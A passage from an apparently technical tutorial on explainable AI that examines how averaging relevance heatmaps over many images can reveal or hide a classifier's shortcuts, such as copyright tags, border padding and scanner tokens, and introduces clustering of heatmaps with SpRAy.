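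A simpler possibility is that the regional sums reflect the clip's total relevance, which approximately equals the estimated severity and so rises with an overestimate and falls with an underestimate. Unless the regional sums are divided by that total, any part of the face may seem to explain the error. The team's results for the mouth are also inconsistent, since the example heatmaps showed more relevance there in people with minimal depression. However, those heatmaps display absolute values, so strong evidence against depression looks the same as strong evidence for it. The team has not tested any of the findings for statistical significance and presents them as hypotheses.

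The regional sums do not add up to the output because the team discarded all relevance outside the chosen parts of the face. The heatmaps showed high relevance on headsets and microphones, probably because participants who wore them were more often depressed in the training data. An additional region for everything outside the face would have given this artefact its own score, at least where the equipment did not overlap the face.

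## Averaging whole heatmaps pixel by pixel

To sum relevance over regions, an analyst has to decide in advance where to look. A mean heatmap needs no regions. It averages the relevance at each pixel position over many images, and the result is again a picture. For $N$ images it is

$$\bar R_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_p^{(n)}$$

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines a global explanation as the expected value of the heatmap over the data distribution, estimated by averaging the heatmaps of $N$ images. Each heatmap explains the class the model predicts for that image. To study a single class such as "horse", an analyst uses only horse photographs and explains the "horse" score in all of them.

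If every heatmap conserves relevance, the pixels of the mean heatmap add up to the mean score. The mean heatmap shows where in the frame the evidence usually lies. A viewer also needs to know what the images usually contain there to work out what the evidence is.

The mean heatmap depends on the images as well as on the classifier. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* took one network that estimates age from brain scans and averaged its LRP maps over the healthy people in each of four cohorts. The region with the highest average relevance was the right half of the cerebellum in a cohort of mostly older people and the right lateral ventricle in the other three.

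### Putting the same thing at the same pixel

Averaging makes sense only if a pixel position means something similar in every image. There are several ways to achieve this, and they align different things:

| Alignment | What shares a position afterwards | What stays misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing to one format | Corners, borders and centre of the frame | Objects, which also become distorted |
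| Using images of one format only | The same, with less distortion | Objects |
| Landmarks on faces | Eyes, nose and mouth, roughly | Areas between landmarks, especially in turned heads |
| A 3D face model | Every modelled point of the face | Hair and background |
| Registration to a brain template | Anatomical areas, roughly | Individual differences in anatomy |

Resizing is the simplest way to give heatmaps the same dimensions. The Fisher vector classifier from the PASCAL VOC case received photographs with their original proportions and sides of at most 480 pixels, so a landscape photograph might be 480 by 360 pixels and a portrait one 360 by 480. If an analyst stretches both heatmaps to 100 by 100 pixels, a copyright tag 96 pixels wide and 12 high covers about 20 by 3 pixels in the first and 27 by 2.5 in the second. The two tags still overlap in the corner, but a horse becomes too narrow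 in the first heatmap and too wide in the second, and it was probably in a different place in each photograph.

Resizing can also change a heatmap's total relevance. If software shrinks a heatmap of 480 by 360 pixels to 100 by 100 by averaging neighbouring pixels, the total falls by a factor of 17.3. For a photograph of 240 by 180 pixels the factor is 4.3, so the smaller photograph would have four times the weight of the larger one in the mean. Multiplying each resized heatmap by its own factor restores the totals. Heatmaps of brains of different sizes need the same correction after warping.

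### Boats and horses in PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed mean heatmaps for boats and horses with both of their classifiers. They describe the boat means as averages over all landscape-format photographs of the class, but the figure caption refers to random samples of 47 to 177 images per class and model. According to the later paper on Clever Hans predictors, they normalised the proportions of the heatmaps before averaging.

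| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | Bottom of the image | Middle of the image |
| Horse | Bottom, especially the bottom-left corner | Around the centre |

The bottom of a boat photograph is usually water. The mean heatmap alone can't rule out that the relevance there falls on quays or beaches, but individual heatmaps support the interpretation that it falls on water. Where a boat appeared below the horizon, the Fisher vector classifier gave positive relevance to the water and negative relevance to the part of the boat that hid it.

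For horses, the bright corner matches the position of the copyright tag. Only about a fifth of the photographs have one, yet the corner stands out because the tags are nearly always in the same area. Many of the other photographs come from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on hurdles and obstacles, whose positions vary between photographs.

The Fisher vector classifier's evidence depends heavily on position, partly because of how the classifier represents an image. It computes eight Fisher vectors, one for the whole image, three for thirds of it and four for its quadrants, and joins them into one vector. The decision rule can therefore give the same texture different weights in different parts of the image. For aeroplanes, the classifier used the sky in the two upper quadrants.

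The deep network's mean heatmaps are harder to interpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues take the heat around the centre as a sign that the network recognises the objects themselves, whose position varies. But photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a network that relied on saddles and riders could produce a similar heatmap. The network's outside-inside ratio of 0.28 for both classes is better evidence, because it is based on each object's actual position. The mean heatmap for ships also highlights the centre, although the network recognises different ships by different parts.

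### Averaging on a standard face

Faces are a more favourable case because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, used this to average heatmaps on one standard frontal face. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit a 3D face model to the photograph and to the standard face, so that every point of the model has a known position in both.
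2. Cover a patch of 15 by 15 pixels around one point in the photograph and record how far the network's confidence falls.
3. Add this drop to the matching patch on the standard face, and repeat for the other points.
4. Divide the total at each pixel by the number of patches that contributed to it.
5. Average the resulting maps over all test images.

The division in the fourth step is necessary because the points of a curved face crowd together at the sides when seen from the front. Without it, the sides would look important and the nose, where points are sparse, would not. The values measure the effect of hiding a patch, so unlike relevance, they don't add up to the network's output.

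John and colleagues applied the method to networks of the same design trained for five tasks. The network for recognising people relied most on the triangle formed by the eyes and nose, the head pose network on the nose, and the facial expression network on the area between the eyebrows. The age network used many parts of the face. Ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps mostly highlighted a large area in the middle of the face, which is uninformative when every photograph is centred on a face.

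John and colleagues had expected the network that classified gender to use the mouth, jaw and cheeks, but after alignment its mean map was strongest at the corners of the eyes. This was hard to see in single maps, which varied with pose and lighting. They suspected the network was using eye make-up, because the training photographs showed celebrities. In a few photographs from the internet, confidence in "male" fell whenever a man wore eye make-up, and confidence in "female" fell, but by less, when a woman wore none. This fits the location in the mean map, but so few photographs are weak evidence for how often make-up decides the network's answer.

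To measure the benefit of alignment, John and colleagues compared mean maps made with no alignment, with landmark alignment and with the 3D model. They darkened the areas that each map highlighted and recorded how much the classifier's confidence fell. The 3D model did best on every measure. Alignment may not explain all of this advantage, because the other two versions slid a patch over the entire image, while the 3D version covered only points on the face.

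### Averaging on a standard brain

Analysts can align brain scans to a template before or after computing the heatmaps. Böhle and colleagues warped the scans first, so their network received only warped brains. *Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* computed each person's saliency map first and then warped the map, which keeps the warp out of the network's input. However, stretching a finished heatmap changes its regional sums unless the analyst corrects for the change in volume.

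Böhle and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of patients and healthy people separately, always explaining the score for Alzheimer's disease. The mean LRP heatmap was much stronger in patients, while the mean guided backpropagation heatmaps were similar in both groups. They take this as a sign that LRP shows evidence specific to the disease. But part of the difference follows from conservation. Healthy people have lower scores for the disease, so their mean LRP heatmap contains less total relevance, wherever it lies.

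They also averaged the heatmaps separately for each classification outcome. Healthy people whom the network mistook for patients had less relevance than real patients, but in similar areas. The similar location is more informative than the lower relevance, because it suggests that the errors came from the same kind of evidence as the correct diagnoses. The network misclassified about 21 of the 172 scans (12 per cent), so the smaller of the two error groups had at most ten scans, too few for a reliable mean.

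Alignment can itself create patterns in an averaged heatmap. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) subtracted the attribution map for healthy people from the one for people with autism and found a rim along the outer edge of the brain. The paper acknowledges that skull-stripping, registration or resampling may have contributed to the rim. It also argues that the rim is not an artefact of a single slice, because it appears in views from three directions. This does not rule out a registration error at the brain's surface, which would appear in all three views because they show the same three-dimensional map.

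Transforming the values before averaging also affects the result. *Rhamba* (2026), a study of brain activity scans, squared the attributions, aligned and normalised the maps, and averaged them over people and five training runs to capture consistent patterns. Squaring works against that aim because it favours a voxel with high attributions in only a few people over one with the same plain mean but more even attributions.

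### Fixed and freely placed features

Suppose all images are 100 by 100 pixels, and a fifth of them contain a 10 by 10 pixel logo whose pixels each have a relevance of 1. If the logo is always in the same corner, the mean relevance there is 0.2. If it is equally likely to appear anywhere, it covers a given pixel in only about 1 per cent of the images that contain it, so the mean is about 0.002 everywhere. The mean heatmap sums to 20 in both cases, but in the second the relevance is spread almost evenly over the image instead of concentrated in the corner. In general, a feature's contribution to the mean at a pixel is the probability that the feature covers that pixel multiplied by its average relevance there when it does.

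Averaging therefore works best for tags, borders and scanner marks. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) found that their classifier recognised leopards by a dark frame around the pictures. A ring two pixels wide at the border covered 23 per cent of the area but contained a median of 89 per cent of the net evidence. This ring is in the same place in every picture of the same size, so averaging would make it stand out further.

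*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* gives another example, a network trained to recognise which of three hospital systems an X-ray came from. The study divided 100 X-rays from one system into a 7 by 7 grid and, for each square, averaged the probability that the network assigned to the correct system. The averages were especially high in the corners, where the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. But on average 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough on their own for a probability of at least 95 per cent, and every X-ray had at least 21 such squares. Someone who looked only at the brightest spots in the mean heatmap might wrongly conclude that covering the token would solve the problem.

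A bright corner in the mean heatmap also isn't a reliable measure of how many images contain the artefact. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every car image in a training set and to none of the cat images. On test images with the square, the heatmap peaked inside it in 96 per cent of cases with a saliency map and 100 per cent with Grad-CAM. On images without the square, it still peaked in the empty corner in 56 and 92 per cent of cases, respectively. The textbook counts this in favour of Grad-CAM as a detector of shortcuts. The peaks in empty corners may occur because the network uses an empty corner as evidence for "cat", since only cat images had one in training. A mean Grad-CAM map could thus have a bright corner even if none of the images contain the artefact.

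Pixel-by-pixel averaging works worst for features that can appear anywhere in an image, and these are common. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* points out that shortcuts often change position from image to image, and that summaries of a whole dataset tend to miss those that a classifier uses only occasionally. Averaging dilutes such a shortcut both because it is rare and because it moves. A mean heatmap with evenly spread relevance is therefore no evidence that a classifier uses no artefact.

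### Spread, sampling error and the number of images

A mean heatmap should come with a second map that shows how much the heatmaps vary. The usual choice is the standard deviation at each pixel:

$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( R_p^{(n)} - \bar R_p \right)^2}$$

If a corner pixel has a relevance of 5 in a fifth of the images and 0 in the rest, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 2. A pixel with a relevance of 1 in every image has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0. A high standard deviation shows that the mean does not describe the typical image, but not whether the images fall into distinct groups.

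The standard error of the mean is smaller, at $s_p / \sqrt{N}$. If the sample is large enough, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean covers the true mean in about 95 per cent of samples. For the corner pixel, this interval would run from about 0.43 to 1.57 with the smallest sample that Lapuschkin and colleagues mention, 47 images, and from 0.71 to 1.29 with the largest, 177 images. Both intervals exclude zero, so we could detect a tag like this one with either sample, but the smaller sample gives only a rough estimate of its strength.

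Resampling gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The bootstrap, the most common version, works as follows:

1. From the $N$ heatmaps, draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean heatmap of this draw.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times or more.
4. At each pixel, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting means as the limits of the interval.

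If a dataset contains several scans of the same person, the analyst should draw people instead of scans. To compare two classifiers, the analyst should use the same draw of images for both and compute the interval for the difference between their means.

Separate 95 per cent intervals for each pixel are too narrow to cover a whole map at once. In a map of 10,000 pixels, about 500 of them will miss the true mean. A stricter version divides the size of each pixel's deviation from its original mean by that pixel's standard error, and records the largest result in the map for each draw. Multiplying the 95th percentile of these largest values by each pixel's standard error gives the distance from the original mean to that pixel's limits. In about 95 per cent of samples, the resulting intervals contain the true means of all pixels.

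Published averages often lack such intervals. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* recalculated the networks' errors on 20 random subsamples, with 47 people from each cohort, but reported each brain region's average relevance as a single number. For one network and cohort, the third ventricle ranked first with 0.153 and the right lateral ventricle second with 0.151. Repeating the averaging on resampled groups of people would show whether this order is stable.

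How many images a stable mean needs depends on how rare the feature is. If an artefact occurs in a fraction $f$ of the images and always has the same relevance, the number of images that brings the 95 per cent interval to within 20 per cent of the mean is

$$N = \left( \frac{1.96}{0.2} \right)^2 \frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Images with the artefact | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96 |
| 20% | 384 |
| 5% | 1,825 |
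| 1% | 9,508 |

Variation in the artefact's relevance or position raises these numbers. John and colleagues compared means of 100 to 10,000 face maps by eye. The main trends were visible with 100 images, and the map hardly changed after 1,000. They conclude that face networks consistently rely on a few features. But the mean would stabilise as $N$ grows even if the heatmaps were very different, because its standard error shrinks. The standard deviation map would be a better test of consistency.

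Resampling images also leaves out the variation between networks. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* averaged absolute saliency over a whole sample of scans for each of four networks. Three of the means showed similar regions, while the fourth varied more. A narrow interval for one network therefore doesn't guarantee a similar mean for another network trained for the same task. *Rhamba* trained its network five times but merged the five runs into one map. Comparing the five means before merging them would show how much of the pattern depends on the training run.

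## What an average hides and how to detect it

Even a mean heatmap with a narrow confidence interval may not resemble the heatmap of any single image, because it can be an average of two opposite patterns.

### Average and individual explanations

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "salient features" for average explanations of what distinguishes one class from another, and warns that for an individual image these "may be meaningless or even wrong". For bicycles, the salient features might be the wheels and the handlebar. If neither is visible in a photograph, a classifier may still recognise the bicycle by another part or by the cyclist. The average explanation would then credit parts that the photograph doesn't show.

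How much an average heatmap hides depends on the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others by sepal length and width. A linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower, while a nonlinear one uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers. In a linear image classifier, the relevance of a pixel is $w_p x_p$, so its mean relevance is $w_p \bar x_p$, and the mean heatmap is the heatmap of the average image. In a deep network, a pixel's effective weight changes from image to image, so the mean heatmap may not correspond to any image.

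In their example for photographs, the deep network's mean heatmap for ships was brightest in the centre, although the network relied on the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. To see how this can happen, suppose half the images have relevances of 6, 4 and 0 in their left, middle and right thirds, and the other half have 0, 4 and 6. The means are 3, 4 and 3, so the middle has the highest mean although it isn't the most relevant third of any image.

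Some attribution methods build averages into the heatmaps of individual images. *VARSHAP* (2025) makes this criticism of methods based on SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. These methods usually simulate the absence of a feature by drawing replacement values from the whole dataset, so their scores may reflect average effects and mislead analysts about subgroups, such as patients whom a factor affects differently from other people. Deconvolution has a similar problem in networks without pooling layers, because its heatmaps then depend only on the network's weights. Samek and colleagues compared it with LRP on handwritten digits and found that the LRP heatmaps followed small rotations of a digit, while the deconvolution heatmaps did not. Inspecting individual heatmaps from such a method would not recover the information lost by averaging.

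### How averaging loses detail

#### Mixture

Suppose that in 80 of 100 photographs, a corner has 10 per cent of the relevance. In the other 20, which have a tag there, it has 80 per cent. The mean share is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24 per cent, which is at least 14 points away from the share in every photograph. Very different datasets can have the same mean:

| Corner's share of the relevance | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
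|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% in every image | 24% | 24% | 0 | 24% |
| 8% in half the images, 40% in the other half | 24% | 24% | 16 points | 40% |
| 10% in 80 images, 80% in 20 images | 24% | 10% | 28 points | 80% |

The first classifier uses the corner a little in every image, while the third relies on it heavily in a fifth of them. The first and second have the same mean and median, so reporting both is not always enough.

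#### Cancellation

A region with a relevance of +0.3 in half the images and −0.3 in the other half has a mean relevance of 0, the same as a region that the classifier ignores.

Relevance can also cancel within a single image. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, in a harbour scene, the Fisher vector classifier treated masts crossing the horizon as evidence for "boat" and several vessels below the horizon as evidence against it. A sum over all the boats could therefore be close to zero even though the classifier responded to many of them. In another photograph, a person blocking the view of the water had strongly negative relevance for "boat". People appear in almost a third of the boat photographs, so someone going by co-occurrence alone might have expected positive relevance.

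#### Movement

If an artefact has 20 per cent of the relevance in every image and is equally likely to appear in any of the four corners, it adds only 5 percentage points to each corner's mean share. An artefact can also change position and be missing from some images. For example, a tag that has 80 per cent of the relevance when present, but appears in only a fifth of the images and is equally likely to be in any corner, adds only 4 points to each corner's mean.

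Treating all four corners as one region restores the full 20 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know the possible positions might take the highest corner share in each image and average those shares over the images. But noise also makes this average high. If the four corners always have shares of 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent in random order, each corner's mean is 5 per cent, while the mean of the highest share is 8 per cent. The analyst therefore needs to compare the result with another, for instance the same average for images of another class.

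#### Region choice

Suppose a horse photograph has a total relevance of 10, of which 7 falls inside the bounding box around the horse. If 3 of those 7 belong to a hurdle in front of the horse, the horse has 40 per cent of the relevance, but its score is 70 per cent. This error is present in each such image's score, so averaging over more of these images doesn't reduce it. If every photograph has a hurdle in the box, the scores may not vary much either.

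The Fisher vector classifier used hurdles as evidence for "horse". Some of the photographs show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so the box probably contains the rider's legs and at least part of the hurdle.

### A smile that counts against old age

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, by Samek and colleagues, describes a VGG-16 network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on Adience, a collection of 26,580 photographs in eight age groups. It chose the correct group for 56.5 per cent of the test photographs and was at most one group off for 90.0 per cent. LRP heatmaps for the group "60+" showed that a broad smile counted as evidence against that group.

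The examples were one photograph of a woman in that age group and three of the same man, aged 48 to 53, smiling to different degrees. Because the three photographs show the same man, the smile is more likely to have caused the difference. But four photographs are too few to establish how often smiles affect the network's answers.

Absolute values would have made this problem hard to spot, because the mouth would simply have looked important, as expected for a network that judges age by the face. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017), Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues trained several networks on the same collection and kept the signs when they summed the colour channels. They also centred the colour scale on zero, so evidence for and against an age group had different colours.

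Even signed relevances can cancel out when averaged over everyone. Suppose the mouth has a relevance of −0.3 for "60+" in people who smile broadly and +0.3 in people who don't. If half the people smile broadly, the mean is 0, and the network seems to ignore the mouth. Separate means for the two groups would show both effects.

The sign of a region's relevance also depends on which output the heatmap explains. In one man's photograph, baldness counted as evidence for both "0–2" and "60+", but against "25–32". Averaging the heatmaps for different age groups could therefore cancel out positive and negative relevance, even within one photograph.

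Samek and colleagues tried to remove the effect of smiling with a second round of pretraining on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities, in which they expected more older people to be smiling. Accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent, and in the four example photographs the smile no longer counted against "60+". However, the network now seemed to associate glasses with older men. Averaging over both sexes would dilute this effect. The higher accuracy doesn't show how much smiling had reduced accuracy before, because the second round also added many more faces to the training.

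### What the ratios missed in the PASCAL VOC classifiers

#### Horses

The Fisher vector classifier uses the copyright tag to recognise horses. The tag is usually outside the horse's box, so using it should raise the outside-inside ratio for horses. But that ratio is 0.40, which is the eighth highest of the 20 classes and slightly below their average of 0.43. An analyst who inspected the classes with the highest ratios first would have started with boats, aeroplanes and birds.

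A mean ratio of 0.40 may come from a mixture of photographs with different ratios. The mean would be 0.40 if the tagged fifth of the photographs had a ratio of 1.2 and the rest had 0.2, just as it would if every photograph had a ratio of 0.40.

The ratio also averages the tag's relevance over the whole background. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a total relevance of 10. The horse's box covers 40 pixels and has a relevance of 6, the tag has 3, and the rest of the background has 1. The relevance per pixel is 4/60 = 0.067 outside the box and 6/40 = 0.15 inside it, so the ratio of outside to inside is 0.44. The tag supplies 30 per cent of the relevance in this image, but the ratio is close to the average for all classes. Any relevance on hurdles inside the box would lower the ratio further.

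The result also depends on the definition used. The formula in the original paper includes all pixels, but in the later paper on Clever Hans predictors, Lapuschkin and colleagues count only those with positive relevance. If the 4 points outside the box in the example come from 15 pixels and the other 45 have no relevance, the density outside rises to 4/15 = 0.267. If all 40 pixels in the box have positive relevance, the ratio rises from 0.44 to 1.78. The second definition makes a small, bright tag much easier to detect, but it is sensitive to tiny relevances. If the 45 empty pixels each had a tiny positive relevance, the ratio would fall back to about 0.44.

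For horses, the bright corner in the mean heatmap was a better warning than the ratio.

#### Aeroplanes

A later cluster analysis showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was 0.09, the lowest of the 20 classes, so the ratio alone would have suggested that this class needed inspection least.

This is evidence against relying on the ratio only if both findings concern the same network and the same preprocessing. In the later paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues say that they analysed the earlier paper's network and that the padding was part of its original preprocessing. They also link to a copy of the network in Caffe's *Model Zoo*, a collection of trained networks, where the entry confirms that the earlier paper used it. The average precision for each of the 20 classes is the same in both papers.

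The team made each photograph square by reducing its longer side to 256 pixels and repeating the edge pixels to fill the remaining area. A landscape photograph of 500 by 375 pixels becomes 256 by 192, with a 32-pixel strip above it and another below. The central crop of 227 by 227 pixels used in the later analysis still contains 17 or 18 pixels of each strip, which together make up about 15 per cent of the input. When the background is a clear sky, the strips are mostly a uniform blue. Portrait photographs have their strips on the left and right, so the position of this artefact also varies between images.

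A low ratio is compatible with the use of padding for several reasons:

- A low density can still add up to a lot of relevance over a large area. If an aeroplane's box covers a quarter of the image, a ratio of 0.09 leaves 21 per cent of the relevance outside it.
- The mean may hide a minority of images. If 0.09 is the average of the images' ratios and no ratio is negative, up to 18 per cent of the images could have a ratio of 0.5 or more.
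- The definition of the ratio doesn't specify whether the padding counts as background. If the team measured only the original photograph, relevance on the padding would not have affected the ratio at all.

Lapuschkin and colleagues take the low ratio as a sign that the network does not mainly depend on the border padding to recognise aeroplanes. This is plausible for the class as a whole, but the padding could still be decisive in individual photographs.

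### Diagnostic plots and their costs

Different plots reveal different errors:

| Diagnostic | Mixture | Cancellation | Movement | Region choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of region scores | Yes | Between images | If there are few positions | No |
| Quantile heatmaps | If the pattern is common enough | Between images | If there are few positions | Sometimes |
| Mean absolute relevance | No | Yes | No | No |
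| Subgroup means | With the right groups | With the right groups | With the right groups | No |
| Individual heatmaps | If the selection includes both patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Histograms and quantiles

In the mixture example, a histogram of the corner's share clearly shows the two groups, with one bar at 10 per cent and another at 80 per cent. Histograms take little computation once the region scores exist, but someone has to look at them, and five regions, 20 classes and two classifiers require 200 histograms. Rare strategies are also easy to dismiss, because three unusual images out of 100 may look like outliers.

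The standard deviation can help an analyst decide which histograms to look at first. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a similar measure of how far a feature's individual effects on a model's output typically lie from their average. In the mixture example, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points, larger than the mean of 24 per cent. Separating the images with a tag from those without one reduces it to zero within each group, while a random split would leave it at about 28.

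Quantile heatmaps can be computed without defining regions. At each pixel, the analyst sorts the relevance values from all images and displays, for example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as three heatmaps. If a corner pixel has a relevance of 5 in a fifth of the images and 0 in the rest, it is 0 in the median heatmap and 5 in the 90th percentile heatmap. An artefact that appears at a given position in a fraction $f$ of the images becomes visible only above the quantile $1 - f$. If a fifth of the images contain a tag that is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, each corner contains the tag in only 5 per cent of all images, so the 90th percentile heatmap would not show it.

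High quantiles also need many images. If an artefact occurs in 1 per cent of images, a random sample of 47, the smallest that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their mean heatmaps, has a 62 per cent chance of missing it. Quantile heatmaps don't conserve relevance either, because the values at different pixels can come from different images. A 90th percentile heatmap may have four bright corners even if no image has more than one.

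When there are only a few curves, the analyst can draw all of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for Breakout, with thin lines for the six training runs and a thick line for their average. With thousands of images, the curves would merge into a solid block, so quantile bands work better.

#### Mean absolute relevance

In the cancellation example, the mean absolute relevance is 0.3, which shows that the region matters even though its mean relevance is 0. This measure is useful only alongside the ordinary mean, because it ignores sign and so cannot distinguish a region that always has +0.3 from one that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3.

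Noise also raises the mean absolute relevance. If a region's relevance is normally distributed around zero, its mean absolute relevance is about 0.8 standard deviations, even though the region has no consistent effect. Averaging positive and negative relevance separately keeps more information. In the cancellation example, this gives +0.15 and −0.15, which add up to the mean of 0 and differ by the mean absolute relevance of 0.3.

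#### Subgroup summaries

An analyst can also sum relevance separately for each group of images. If $G$ is a group of images and $M$ a region, the pooled relevance is

$$R(M, G) = \sum_{n \in G} \sum_{p \in M} R_p^{(n)}$$

If every image belongs to exactly one group and every pixel to exactly one region, the pooled values add up to the total relevance of the dataset. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. They divided the samples into three clusters and found that in one cluster the ingredients stood out as evidence for high strength, which a single sum over all samples would have hidden.

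*Regional Explanations* (2026) divides the data into groups with similar explanations, and describes choosing the groups as a key challenge. *GRANITE* (2026) chooses them by repeatedly splitting the data, and finds that attribution methods that disagree over a whole dataset can agree within suitable groups. This suggests that some disagreements between heatmaps come from pooling dissimilar images. But apparent groups can also arise by chance. If 20 unrelated ways to split the images are each tested at a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent.

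*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) checks for accidental groups by refitting its models after small random changes to the data. In one example, it fits a simple model of fuel consumption around each of 157 cars, sorts the models into three groups and combines the groupings from all refits. Cars that repeatedly end up together are more likely to form a real group. The analyst has to fit the models many times, which takes a lot of computation if each refit means training a deep network.

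Plotting individual scores against a property of the data can suggest useful groups. Samek and colleagues reproduce an example from a model that predicts mortality from the medical data of 14,407 people. On average, greater age raised the predicted risk, but people of the same age had quite different scores for age, partly because its effect depended on sex. This interaction made the predicted risk slightly higher for women at young ages and much higher for men at around 60, but it had almost disappeared in the oldest group. Averaging over both sexes would have hidden the reversal.

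A clear difference between groups can be misinterpreted. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared how many horses their two classifiers found in photographs with and without hurdles. Both did better with hurdles, which suggested that both used them as evidence. But the photographs with hurdles also tended to have tall, narrow bounding boxes, because they were of horses jumping towards the camera. The heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the deep network relied on the horse and the rider's knees.

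#### The nearest and farthest heatmaps

To find out whether the mean resembles any real heatmap, an analyst can calculate each heatmap's distance from it:

$$d_n = \sqrt{\sum_p \left( R_p^{(n)} - \bar R_p \right)^2}$$

If even the heatmap closest to the mean looks different from it, the mean probably combines several patterns. The heatmaps farthest from it may show rare strategies, but they may also come from images with unusually high scores, which make all relevance larger. Normalising the heatmaps first reduces this problem.

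Small shifts also distort the distance. Suppose two heatmaps each have a patch of ten pixels with a relevance of 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the patches don't overlap, the distance between the heatmaps is √20 ≈ 4.5, whether the patches are next to each other or at opposite ends of the image. The distance from either heatmap to an empty one is only √10 ≈ 3.2. The heatmap of a horse that has moved slightly can therefore seem more unusual than an empty heatmap. Shrinking the heatmaps first makes the distance less sensitive to small shifts.

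The nearest and farthest heatmaps are extremes by design, so the analyst should also look at a random selection. At ten seconds each, viewing five of the nearest, five of the farthest and ten random heatmaps takes a little over three minutes per class, or about 67 minutes per classifier for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. Looking at individual heatmaps is also the most direct way to notice that a region contains something other than the object, such as a hurdle inside a horse's box.

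### When an average is enough

An average is enough when the question is about the dataset as a whole. If all images in the mixture example have the same total relevance, the corner does supply 24 per cent of the classifier's evidence. An analyst who only wants to know whether this percentage falls after retraining doesn't need the individual images, as long as the test images and the method stay the same.

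An average can also describe individual images if the spread is small. In any distribution, at most 4 per cent of values are more than five standard deviations from the mean. If the corner's mean share is 24 per cent and the standard deviation is 2 points, at least 96 per cent of the images have a share between 14 and 34 per cent. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the range is too wide to be useful. A small spread doesn't show that the region was well chosen, so the analyst still has to check what it contains.

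If the measure cannot be negative, a very low average can rule out a common artefact, because the fraction of images with a value of at least $t$ cannot exceed the mean divided by $t$. For example, if a corner has 0.5 per cent of the positive relevance on average, it can have half or more in at most 1 per cent of the images, which could still be 10,000 images in a dataset of a million.

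## Clustering heatmaps to find distinct strategies

Averaging heatmaps separately for subgroups reveals a classifier's strategies only if the analyst already knows how to divide the images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their paper on Clever Hans predictors, finds the groups by clustering the heatmaps of one class. An analyst then looks at a few examples from each cluster. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one strategy, a recurring pattern of evidence that the classifier uses to reach the same label.

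### How SpRAy works

The method has six steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class, always for the same output.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells, which turns each heatmap into a list of 400 numbers.
3. Link each heatmap to the heatmaps most similar to it. The links form a similarity graph.
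4. Write the graph as a matrix called the Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Sort the eigenvalues and look for the eigengap, a sudden large jump from one to the next. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
6. Assign each heatmap to a cluster and inspect the images and heatmaps in each one.

Suppose the heatmaps of six horse photographs each have a total relevance of 100. For simplicity, the analyst reduces each heatmap to two cells, one for the corner where a copyright tag might be and one for the rest of the image.

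| Heatmap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 5 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Rest | 95 | 90 | 85 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The analyst links each heatmap to its two nearest neighbours, the two heatmaps whose numbers differ least from its own. Each link counts in both directions, even if only one of the heatmaps is among the other's nearest neighbours. Here, heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, as are 4, 5 and 6, and no link joins the two groups.

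The matrix $W$ has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix $D$ has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is the difference between them:

$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

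An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of six numbers, one per heatmap, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by $L$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which the multiplication stretches it. If the squares of the numbers $v_i$ add up to 1, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

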